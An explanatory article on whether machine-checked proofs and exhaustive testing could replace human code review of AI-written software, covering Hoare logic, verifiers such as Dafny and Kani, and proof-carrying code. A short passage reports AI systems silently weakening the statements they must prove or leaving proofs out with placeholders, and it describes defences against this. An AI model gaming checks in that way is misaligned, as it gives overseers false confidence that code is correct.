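# Formal verification and exhaustive testing as substitutes for human review of AI-written software

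## What human review does and what would have to replace it

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets an exact specification. Exhaustive testing aims to show the same thing by running the program on every possible input and checking each result. Both ideas are decades old, but for most of that time engineers applied them only to software whose faults could kill people or cost a fortune. AI systems now write code faster than people can read it, so some researchers propose replacing human review with proof or complete testing. Whether either method can replace review depends on what review accomplishes.

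### What reviewers do

Human review here means that a person other than the author reads code before anyone uses it. It is part of the daily routine at most software companies. A developer who wants to change a program opens a *pull request*, a bundle of proposed edits. One or more reviewers read it, comment, ask for revisions, and accept or reject it. If they accept it, the developer *merges* it into the shared code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) explains that this process is a lightweight descendant of code inspection, in which a team held structured meetings with fixed roles. Michael Fagan described inspection at IBM in 1976. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that the full procedure ran from planning to follow-up and could take up to 3% of a project's effort.

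*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) finds that developers mainly expect review to improve code and catch defects early, and then to help them learn from one another. Reviewers also judge design, and may propose a different solution or ask why the change is needed at all. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists further benefits, including shared ownership of the code and a record of the reasons behind it.

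Review also makes someone answerable for a change, which is valuable even when the reviewer finds no fault. LeadDev reported in *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) that Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, must have a person review every change to satisfy its controls under SOC 2, an auditing standard for firms that handle customers' data. An auditor who looks at a change can then see who reviewed it.

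### How well review finds defects

The best-known figures come from Capers Jones, a consultant who spent decades collecting data on software projects. Jones wrote in *Estimating Software Costs* (2007) that formal inspections are about twice as effective at finding bugs as any known form of testing, and that most forms of testing find fewer than 30% of them. LeadDev cites 2008 research by Jones in which inspections found 60–65% of defects. If an inspection finds 65% of the defects in a program and one round of testing finds 30% of the remainder, about a quarter survive, so companies combine several methods. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021), Jones wrote that the American average in 2011 was about 85% of defects removed before delivery, and that no one gets above 95% without inspections and static analysis (programs that examine code without running it) before testing begins.

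These numbers are old and describe the slow, formal procedure with meetings and moderators, which is not what most companies do now. The testing half of the comparison is also dated. The blog post *Final roundup of facts from Capers Jones* points out that the "unit testing" in Jones's data does not appear to be the automatic kind that modern teams run at every change.

The evidence for the lighter modern practice is less favourable. Monperrus summarises two studies at Microsoft. In the first, Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' comments were mostly about style, small improvements and the intent of the change, even though developers named finding defects as a main reason for reviewing. In the second, Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", by which they meant deep errors of logic, and that reviews are valuable for maintainability and shared knowledge.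 Only about 1% of review comments concern security, according to the survey *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024).

Heartbleed is the standard example of a bug that reviewers miss. It was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet relies on to encrypt traffic. In a keep-alive message, the other party sent some data with a number giving its length, and the server sent the same data back. The code did not compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the bug survived two years of code review, exposed the private communications of millions of users and cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars to repair. One case can't show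 how often review fails, but this one illustrates a kind of defect that is hard to see by reading, because the fault was a missing check in code that otherwise looked reasonable.

### Why the question is pressing now

AI generated about 25% of new code at Google in 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The full claim by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was that this code is AI-generated and approved by engineers, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. By October, Pichai was calling the percentage "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

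Anthropic's figure is higher. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company reported that its AI system Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic, which sells Claude, did not define a "contribution" and acknowledged that no outside party had verified several of its internal metrics, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Nobody has measured the share of AI-written code across the industry. The closest estimate comes from a survey by Sonar, a vendor of code-checking tools, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of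 the code they committed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

The best evidence of what happened to review as AI wrote more code comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which uses the internal records of one mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers adopted the AI tools at different times, the researchers could measure how much each developer's monthly output changed after adoption and subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same.

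Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The estimated gain from AI itself was smaller, about 1.46 times, after allowing for everything else that changed in the company from month to month. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
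|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of developers reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share that a reviewer approved without comment stayed at about half. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its old level, so people reviewed more than before even though the reviewed share fell from 89% to 68%. But the volume that no second person reviewed grew much faster, roughly ninefold on these figures, as its share rose from 11% to 32%. The developer who opened a request may have read what the AI wrote, but He and colleagues count only reviews by someone else.

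The company's records showed no loss from this. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. At Google, Pichai reported a third fewer rollbacks in the four weeks after the company introduced its Argon model, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. These measures are too coarse to show whether the lost reading had caught much. He et al. describe theirs as short-horizon proxies that miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and a bug like Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years, would not have shown up within ten months of the target. They also studied a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, and their figures on review describe its history rather than estimate what AI causes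 elsewhere.

### The basic terms

Before a machine can replace the human reviewer, someone must state what it should check. A *specification* is an exact statement of what a program must do, written so that a machine can compare code with it. For the faulty OpenSSL function, part of the specification might be that the reply to every request contains only data from that request. The *implementation* is the code that runs.

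A *test* runs the implementation on one chosen input. The *test oracle* is whatever decides whether the result is right, which may be a stored answer, a second program or a person looking at a screen. A vulnerable server would have passed a test that sent a one-byte request with the correct length, or a million requests with correct lengths, because only a request with a false length could expose the fault.

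A *proof* is a chain of logical steps showing that the implementation meets the specification in every case the specification covers, including requests that misstate their length. An attempt to prove the old OpenSSL code correct would have failed at the step that copies the data, because that step is correct only if the stated length is no greater than the real one, and nothing in the code guaranteed this. A *proof checker* is a program that examines each step and rejects the whole proof if any step does not follow, no matter who or what wrote it. People write and check proofs in a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and the small part that checks them is its *kernel*.

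A proof is about a mathematical model of the program, but the program itself runs on a physical machine. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running program. It includes the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware, and the assumptions about the environment, such as what the network can send.

### The argument that nobody needs to read proved code

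Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that formal verification has stayed rare because, for most systems, proving the code correct costs more than the bugs are expected to cost. AI systems are now becoming good at writing proofs, and their hallucinations do no harm here because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann would therefore rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Once it can do so, "we wouldn't even need to bother looking at the AI-generated code any more", just as programmers do not look at the machine code that a compiler produces.

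Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and so has a stake in the matter, reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of testing. He argues that tests give confidence that is hard to quantify, and that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed way of testing, whereas one proof covers every input. He wants people to focus on specifications and design, and to let the AI write the implementation as long as it proves that its code meets the specification.

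Neither of them sets the argument out in numbered steps, but it needs four premises:

1. **Coverage.** The proof, or the set of tests, checks the implementation in every case that can arise.
2. **Specification.** What it checks the implementation against is what people want the program to do.
3. **Trusted base.** Everything the check relies on works correctly.
4. **Cost.** The check is affordable at the rate at which AI writes code.

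*Conclusion:* nobody needs to read the implementation in order to know that it is correct.

The first three premises concern a single program. If they hold, a reviewer will find nothing in that program that departs from what people want. The fourth determines only how many programs the conclusion covers, and without it the argument applies to only a few showpiece programs. Kleppmann supports this fourth premise by extrapolation. At the end of 2025 a specialist still had to guide the AI through a proof, but Kleppmann expected full automation "in the next few years". He is cautious about the specification and predicts that the difficulty will move there. De Moura contributes most on the trusted base. He asks for a kernel of a few thousand lines, independent reimplementations to cross-check it, and a verifier that does not come from the AI's vendor.

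The four conditions are stricter than any that human review satisfies. No reviewer covers every case, and even the formal inspections in Jones's data missed a third or more of the defects. A check that falls somewhat short of the conditions could therefore still beat the review it replaces. But defending this weaker claim takes measurements of both methods on the same code, not logic alone.

Monperrus proposes to replace the human reviewer without requiring formal proof. In his position paper, which contains no new data, AI agents review what other agents write, and people step in when the agents are unsure or the risk is high. Mandatory human review does become a bottleneck, as it did at the company studied by He and colleagues. Monperrus's claim that people rubber-stamp agent-written code is less well supported, since the study he cites dates from 2015. His replacement also fails the coverage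 condition, because AI review, like human review, produces only an opinion of the code. He concedes that a model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Requiring several different models to approve each change, as he proposes, would make shared errors rarer, but by an unknown amount.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Humans out of the loop" can mean that nobody reads the code, nobody reads the specification, or nobody is accountable for the result. The argument above supports only the first.

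The argument doesn't justify leaving the specification unread, because its second premise is about what people want, and a proof checker has no access to that. If an AI writes the code, the specification and the proof, and no person reads them, the checker can establish only that two pieces of AI output agree with each other. Kleppmann's comparison with compilers supports this. Programmers ignore machine code because they read the source code above it, and in his scheme the specification takes the place of the source code. He does imagine AI helping to translate between formal and ordinary language, and calls the danger of losing something in translation manageable, but someone still has to read the translation.

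Answerability is a separate matter, since it is a relation between people. A person can answer for code without having read it, as a manufacturer answers for a supplier's part. Monperrus himself keeps human approval for regulated code, where a named person must bear legal accountability. It is harder to say what that person would need to know. At Honeycomb, pull requests had roughly doubled in a year with about 40% more engineers. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow there, asked in comments to LeadDev whether a person may approve a change because a second copy of the AI has reviewed it, if "zero people" understand the resulting code in production. A proof would give that person better grounds for approval than an AI's opinion does, but it would not teach anyone how the code works, which someone at the company has to know when the requirements change or the system fails.

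## How a program is proved correct

A proof meets the coverage condition by reasoning about variables instead of particular values, much as one proof about right-angled triangles covers all of them. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces the method to Alan Turing's 1949 paper on checking a large routine, Robert Floyd's 1967 paper on assigning meanings to programs, and Tony Hoare's 1969 paper, whose notation programmers still use.

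### From code to formulas

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, described a piece of code by two statements about its variables: a *precondition*, which must be true before the code runs, and a *postcondition*, which will be true afterwards. Together with the code, they form a *Hoare triple*, now usually written {P} C {R}, which means that if P is true when the code C starts, and C finishes, then R is true at the end. P and R together are the specification. Whoever calls the code has to make P true and may then rely on R.

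A triple is a claim about running code, so the next step is to turn it into an ordinary formula. Hoare's rule for assignment does most of this work. Take two lines of code, where `:=` means "becomes":

```
x := x + 1
y := 2 * x
```

Suppose the postcondition is y ≤ 20. The last line sets y to 2x, so y ≤ 20 will hold after it exactly when 2x ≤ 20 holds before it. The line above sets x to x + 1, so 2x ≤ 20 will hold after that line exactly when 2(x + 1) ≤ 20 holds before it. The code therefore meets its postcondition whenever x starts at 9 or less. Each step takes the statement that must hold after an assignment and replaces the variable with the expression assigned to it.

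If the precondition is x ≤ 5, all that remains is to prove that x ≤ 5 implies 2(x + 1) ≤ 20. A formula of this kind is called a *verification condition*. It contains arithmetic and logic but no code, and a program can compute it.

### The midpoint of two integers

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. To do this it needs a position m between two positions lo and hi. A reasonable specification is that if 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, then lo ≤ m ≤ hi. The obvious code is `m := (lo + hi) / 2`, where the division rounds down. Substituting the expression for m gives the verification condition:

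0 ≤ lo ≤ hi implies lo ≤ (lo + hi)/2 ≤ hi.

This is easy to prove for mathematical integers. Because lo ≤ hi, the sum lo + hi is at least 2 × lo and at most 2 × hi, so half of it lies between lo and hi. Rounding down cannot take the result below lo, because lo is a whole number.

The code is still wrong on most computers. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and in many languages a larger result wraps round to the negative end of the range. If lo is 1,500,000,000 and hi is 2,000,000,000, their sum is 3,500,000,000, which the machine stores as −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, which is not a position in any list.

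*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported this fault in the binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, where it went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, and it stayed there for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The fault appears only in lists of roughly a billion elements or more, far larger than programmers expected to handle when Bentley wrote the book.

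Bloch concluded that programmers must test their programs as well as prove them. But Bentley did test this one, and no test on a list of ordinary size would have exposed the fault. The proof missed it because it used numbers without an upper limit. Hoare had already addressed this problem in 1969, when he listed three things a machine might do when a result is too large: never complete the operation, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap round. A proof that depends on one of these must state which. The midpoint code goes wrong in all three cases. If the machine returns the largest number, the midpoint is 1,073,741,823, which is below lo. If the operation never completes, the triple is vacuously true, because it specifies a result only for code that finishes.

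Whether a tool catches the fault therefore depends on which integers it uses. The standard integers in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, have no upper limit, so the verifier can prove the simple formula correct. Kani, a checker for Rust programs, uses the actual 32-bit types and reports the overflow.

The usual repair is `m := lo + (hi − lo) / 2`. A proof for machine integers must show that no intermediate result leaves the 32-bit range, as well as that the answer is right:

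1. Because 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the difference hi − lo is at least 0 and at most hi. It fits in 32 bits because hi does.
2. Half of that difference, rounded down, is at least 0 and at most hi − lo.
3. Adding lo gives at least lo and at most lo + (hi − lo), which is hi. The sum therefore fits in 32 bits, and lo ≤ m ≤ hi.

For the two values above, the difference is 500,000,000, its half is 250,000,000 and m is 1,750,000,000.

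The first step uses the whole precondition. If lo could be negative, say −2,000,000,000, then hi − lo could reach 4,000,000,000 and overflow too, as a post on Microsoft's developer blog points out. The proof holds for every pair of integers that satisfies the precondition, but every caller must satisfy it, and a tool can check that each one does.

### Loops and termination

Working backwards through the code fails at a loop, because nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. The following code finds the largest element of a list `a` that holds n numbers, where n is at least 1 and positions count from 0:

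```
best := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > best:
        best := a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

Hoare's rule for loops requires a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true when the loop begins and true again after every pass. Here the invariant is that i lies between 1 and n, and that `best` is the largest of the first i elements. The proof has three parts:

- **Before the loop,** i is 1 and `best` is the first element, which is the largest of the first one.
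- **During a pass,** assume the invariant holds and i is less than n. The code compares `best` with the next element and keeps the larger, so `best` is now the largest of the first i + 1 elements. Then i goes up by one, and the invariant holds again.
- **After the loop,** i is no longer less than n. The invariant rules out more than n, so i equals n and `best` is the largest of all n elements.

These three short arguments cover a list of any length with any contents. The hard part is choosing an invariant that stays true after every pass and is strong enough to imply the postcondition when the loop ends. "`best` is one of the elements" stays true but doesn't imply that `best` is the largest. `i < n` looks natural but fails on the last pass, when `i` reaches `n`. Dafny's tutorial uses the same mistake as an example.

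Nothing so far shows that the loop ends. If someone deleted the loop's body, the invariant would still hold after every pass because nothing would change, but the program would run forever. Hoare acknowledged that his rules prove only what is true *if* the program finishes, which is now called *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* adds a proof that it finishes. To prove that, the program's author names a whole number that gets smaller on every pass and can't fall below zero, which in this loop is n − i. Dafny can often infer the number, and otherwise the author writes it down.

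### What the tools ask of the author

Today's tools differ mainly in who proves the verification conditions.

| | SMT-based verifiers (Dafny, Verus, SPARK) | Proof assistants (Lean, Rocq, Isabelle) | Bounded model checkers (Kani) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the author supplies** | Preconditions, postconditions, invariants, some hints | The specification and the steps of the proof | A short test-like function and a limit on loop passes |
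| **Feedback after a failure** | The condition the tool could not prove | The exact statement still to prove | Inputs that break the code |
| **Usual way of failing** | The search gives up on a true condition | The author runs out of time or ideas | The formula is too large to solve |

An *SMT solver* is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, including formulas about arithmetic. A verifier uses the solver to search for values that make a verification condition false. If the solver shows that none exist, the condition always holds. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. SBV, a library that connects programs in the language Haskell to such solvers, includes the faulty midpoint code as an example. The solver returns 2,147,475,456 and 2,147,483,646, for which the code computes a midpoint of −4,097.

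The solver may find neither a proof nor a counterexample for a formula about every element of a list. According to Dafny's tutorial, an error message therefore has two possible causes, which can be difficult to tell apart. Either the code doesn't match the specification, or it does but the tool can't prove it.

A proof can also fail because Dafny, by design, uses only a method's specification and ignores its body when it checks code that calls the method. In the tutorial, the postcondition of a correct absolute-value method guarantees only that the result is not negative, so Dafny cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3 until the programmer strengthens the postcondition. Ignoring bodies makes checking fast and lets anyone later replace a body without invalidating the callers' proofs, as long as the new body meets the same specification.

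Proofs that rely on a solver's search can also stop working when nothing is wrong with the code. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes memory-handling code that he had proved seven years earlier in SPARK, a language for high-integrity software. The code had not changed, but the latest prover searched differently and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem, who is chief product officer at AdaCore, which makes SPARK's tools, expected to spend several days on the repair, but an AI agent did it in about an hour.

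In a proof assistant, the user directs the proof with commands called *tactics*, such as "use induction on the length of the list" or "treat the two cases separately". After each command the assistant displays what is left to prove, and at the end its kernel checks every step. This method can produce proofs far beyond what automatic search can find, but it takes much more work. The proof of CompCert, a compiler for the language C, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The paper, by a verification researcher, also describes giving an AI agent a proof about another compiler. The agent wrote a piece of the proof, ran Rocq, read the error and tried again, sometimes for many hours unattended. Precise error messages help an AI, as they help a person, by showing where the argument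 fails.

The families overlap. For example, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses a recent feature of the Lean proof assistant that lets users state specifications as Hoare triples.

*Model checking* examines every state that a system can reach. Bounded model checkers do this for ordinary code, up to a limit on how often each loop runs. The user writes a *harness*, which looks like a unit test except that it calls the code with "any value of this type" in place of a chosen input. The Kani checker, described in *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), writes out each loop body a fixed number of times, so that no loops remain, and adds a check that the loop has finished by then. It translates the result, bit by bit, into one large formula that has a solution only if some run breaks a check. If a solver finds a solution, the user gets the inputs that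 cause the failure. If the solver shows that there is none, the code passes for every input the harness allows.

Kani's tutorial shows how this differs from testing. Its example is a small function that reads one position past the end of a list, in code where the programmer has switched off Rust's automatic bounds checks. Randomly generated tests pass because reading slightly past the end often doesn't crash anything, but Kani reports the invalid read.

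The drawback of this automation is the size of the formula. Delmas and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, tried Kani on a function from the company's Firecracker software that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The loop never needs more than 93 passes, so writing it out 94 times would cover every case, but the solver had not finished after an hour. With a loop invariant and a decreasing number added by hand, verification took 0.54 seconds. The faster run proved less because the solver could not derive that the result divides both inputs. The postcondition states only that the result is greater than zero.

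A harness can also exclude too many inputs. If its assumptions rule out every input, no check can fail, and Kani reports success for any code. Delmas and colleagues therefore advise reviewing the assumptions as carefully as the code.

### Proving a fast program equal to a simple one

The clearest statement of what a program should do is often another program that is simple to read but too slow to use. The Fibonacci numbers begin 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and each is the sum of the two before it. A function written directly from this definition calls itself twice at every step and needs about 40 billion calls to find the fiftieth number after the initial zero. A loop that remembers the last two numbers finds it in 49 passes.

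Dafny's tutorial uses a slow definition of the Fibonacci numbers, fib, as the specification for a faster version. The postcondition is that the fast version returns fib(n). Its loop keeps two variables, a and b, and the invariant is that a equals fib(i − 1) and b equals fib(i). Each pass replaces a with b and b with a + b, so a becomes fib(i) and b becomes fib(i − 1) + fib(i), which is fib(i + 1) by definition. The invariant holds again once i goes up by one. A person can learn what the fast code computes by reading only the slow definition.

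The same approach works for the midpoint. The specification lo ≤ m ≤ hi accepts code that always returns lo, so Kani's tutorial suggests a stricter one, that the 32-bit result must equal (lo + hi)/2 computed with 64-bit integers. This is the original naive formula, but it cannot overflow here because the sum of two 32-bit integers always fits in 64 bits.

Cryptography suits equivalence proofs especially well, because a cipher has an exact published definition while its implementations contain many tricks for speed. A tutorial from Galois, a company that develops verification tools, includes a case study that checks a real Rust implementation of the Salsa20 cipher. The case study uses Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms.

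### Proofs about machine code from untrusted authors

A proof about source code does not show that the compiler translated the code correctly. Developers can use a formally verified compiler, such as CompCert, or prove the property of the compiled program directly. The second approach uses the same logic, because each machine instruction has an exact effect on the processor's registers and memory, and a tool can work backwards through instructions as it does through assignments. If an instruction reads from memory, the proof must also show that the program is allowed to read that address.

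Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, used this approach to let a computer safely run machine code from someone it had no reason to trust. The procedure has four steps:

1. The host, which is the computer that will run the code, publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The producer writes the code and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host computes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that condition.
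4. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code at full speed, with no further safety checks.

Altering the code in transit cannot make the host accept code that violates the policy. The host computes a different condition from the altered code, and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and pick out the network traffic an application wants. The host had to check each proof only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. According to Necula, the filters then ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the standard system, which interpreted each instruction and checked memory accesses at run time.

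The method works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding a proof may take insight, long searches and many failed attempts. To check it, a program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. Necula reported that a simple version of the checker takes only a couple of pages of code. He found producing the proofs much harder and doubted that proving programs after the fact would scale to realistic sizes. He hoped that compilers would generate the proofs as they translated the code.

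The third step does not depend on who wrote the code. Necula contrasted this with digital signatures, which establish only that the code came from a trusted person, who may still make mistakes or act maliciously. The same reasoning applies to AI. In *vericoding*, an AI receives a specification and writes both the code and a proof that the code meets it. Bursuc and colleagues sent the checker's error messages back to the AI and allowed five attempts on most tasks. The AI could also change its code to make the proof easier, as code producers in Necula's scheme could by inserting extra safety checks. The checker examines only the final code and proof, so the AI does not have to explain such changes as an author might to a human reviewer.

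This independence from the author holds only while the author can't change the statement to be proved. Necula's host wrote the policy and computed the condition itself. An AI that edits a whole file of code, specifications and proofs can change the statement or leave out proofs. Lean, for example, has a placeholder called `sorry` that stands in for a missing proof, so Bursuc and colleagues searched every answer for it and similar shortcuts before counting a success. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that AI systems sometimes silently weaken the statement they are supposed to prove. Fixing the statement in advance, where the AI can't edit it, prevents this, though the checker itself could still have errors.

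### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do. Correctness is not a trivial property, so no tool can always determine correctly, for every program, whether it meets its specification.

No tool can decide, for every program, whether it always finishes and returns the largest element of a list. If a tool could, it could also decide whether any given program P finishes. We would build a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then runs the loop from earlier in this section. The new program is correct exactly when P finishes, so checking its correctness would tell us whether P finishes. Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program.

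The theorem rules out a procedure that answers correctly for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct, as the proofs above show. It also allows a tool that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know", provided that the tool sometimes answers "don't know" or runs forever. Dafny's unproved conditions and Kani's hour without a result are practical examples, although both tools usually fail because the search takes too much computation, rather than because of the theorem.

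For new code the restriction is milder still, because nobody needs to judge arbitrary programs. A company could refuse to run any code that arrives without a valid proof, as Necula's host did. It would reject some correct programs because nobody had found a proof for them. Their author, human or AI, could look for a better proof or rewrite the program to make it easier to prove correct.

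## When every case can be tested

If a program has few enough possible inputs, a computer can check it by running it on all of them, and nobody has to find a loop invariant. Edsger Dijkstra (1970) seems to rule this out in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

Dijkstra based the remark on a calculation. A computer at his university could multiply any two 27-bit integers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but he couldn't test only those because nobody knew in advance which ones they would be.

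Whether the remark holds therefore depends on the number of cases and the speed of the machine. The blog post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing proves a function correct if it has a finite number of possible inputs and the tests cover all of them. A machine that checks a billion multiplications a second would finish Dijkstra's test in about seven months, and a thousand of these machines would finish it in five hours.

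### What exhaustive testing requires

Passing every test amounts to a proof only if the program and the tests meet four requirements:

1. **The cases are finite and few.** For a program that remembers nothing between runs, a case is one input. For any other program, a case is an input together with everything the program remembers when the input arrives.
2. **The program is deterministic.** The same case must always give the same result. If the program consults a clock, a random number or another computer, one successful run shows only that it can succeed.
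3. **A test oracle covers every case.** Nobody can look up four billion answers by hand, so the oracle has to be another program, usually a slower and simpler one.
4. **The test environment matches the one in use.** A different compiler, processor or setting can change a result.

The oracle can take longer to run than the program under test. One 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer that runs 100 million tests a second can test them all in 43 seconds. If the oracle needs 10,000 processor cycles for each answer, as a high-precision calculation can, one core running at three billion cycles a second takes about four hours to compute all the answers.

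### How quickly the cases multiply

Each additional bit of input doubles the work.

| Input | Number of cases | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4.3 seconds |
| Two 27-bit integers | 1.8 × 10^16 | 7 months |
| Two non-negative 32-bit integers, the first no larger than the second | 2.3 × 10^18 | 73 years |
| One 64-bit number | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
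| Two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years |

The ordered pairs in the third row are the inputs that the midpoint code accepts. A thousand machines could test them all in 27 days, so a company that cared enough could do it. Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers would take a billion machines ten trillion years, and no budget would be enough for that.

Memory makes exhaustive testing much harder. A program that keeps one kilobyte of data can be in about 10^2466 states, and its response to an input may depend on which state it is in. Testers usually reach these states by calling the program's operations in various orders. With ten operations, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty calls. Running them all at a billion sequences a second would take about 3,000 years, even if the operations took no inputs.

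Many of those sequences lead to the same state, which sometimes makes the problem manageable. Suppose a lift controller has 50 reachable states and responds to 12 kinds of event. There are endless sequences of events, but only 600 combinations of a state and an event. Testing each combination once covers every sequence, however long, provided that the 50 states account for everything the controller stores. The tester has to look inside the program to confirm this. If the tester overlooks a counter that overflows after a month of operation, passing all 600 tests doesn't prove that the controller is correct.

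Running several threads at once adds more cases to test, because the threads' steps can interleave in different orders. According to the blog post *Your AI Just Wrote 500 Lines of Code*, n threads of m steps each can interleave in (nm)!/(m!)^n ways. The post gives the number for three threads of ten steps as "billions", but the formula gives about 5.5 trillion. An ordinary test can't choose among these orders, since the operating system decides which thread runs next, so the same test may pass a thousand times and then fail. Testing every order requires a tool that takes over the scheduling.

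The post also argues that the problem disappears for pure code, which only turns inputs into outputs and changes nothing else. This is correct because threads that share no changeable data can't interfere with one another. But this is of limited help for a booking system or a database, whose purpose is to let many users change the same data.

### Testing every 32-bit number

Mathematical functions such as sine and logarithm come close to the ideal case. They take one number, keep nothing from earlier calls and have an exact definition. Computers usually store such numbers in *floating-point* form, which resembles scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, both in binary. Most results don't fit exactly, so the best a function library can return is a *correctly rounded* result, meaning the exact answer rounded to a number that the format can represent.

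Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, compared 13 widely used libraries, including those of Apple, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia. For functions of one 32-bit number, they tested every finite value, about 4.28 billion. They checked the results against GNU MPFR, which calculates to as many digits as the user requests. Checking the libraries against each other would have been risky, because for several functions different libraries had their largest error on the same input, which suggests that they share code and therefore mistakes.

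Every library rounded all its square roots correctly. LLVM's library also rounded every result correctly for all the one-input functions it offers, and the GNU C library did so for 30 of its functions. But most libraries that offer Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves, returned some values for them that were wrong by millions of times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers.

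Earlier tests had found many smaller errors. *RLIBM-32* (2021) reports that several functions in the GNU C library and another library, MetaLibm, gave wrong results for several million 32-bit inputs, or around one in a thousand. A random sample of a few thousand inputs would probably have shown that these functions were faulty, but only a complete test or a proof can show that a repaired version has no wrong results left. Most of these errors affect just the last digit, but they can matter when many calculations build on one another. Gladman and colleagues cite missed particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider as a possible consequence of differences between libraries.

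Test results for the same functions also depend on how the processor rounds. Processors offer four standard ways to round: to the nearest number, up, down, or towards zero. AMD's 32-bit hyperbolic tangent passed on every input when the processor rounded to nearest. But Gladman and colleagues report that when the processor rounds towards zero, the function returns exactly 1 for an input of about 9.011. The true value is slightly below 1, so the correct result is the largest 32-bit number below 1. An exhaustive test that only rounds to nearest cannot reveal this fault, because the rounding mode is in effect a second input.

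Park, Kim and Nagarakatte (2025), in *RLibm-MultiRound*, address this problem in RLIBM, a project that uses the complete list of inputs to build functions as well as to check them. The method has three steps:

1. For every input, an oracle calculates the correct result.
2. The program works out which 64-bit values would round to that result. These form a small interval.
3. A solver looks for a polynomial whose value falls inside the interval for every input at once.

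The guarantee used to depend on rounding to nearest, because any other mode could push an intermediate result out of its interval. The library therefore had to switch modes before and after each call, and each switch took up to 40 processor cycles. Park and colleagues instead calculated the lowest and highest values that each sequence of operations could produce under any of the four modes, and chose polynomials that keep both values inside the interval. The resulting functions are correct in every mode and more than twice as fast.

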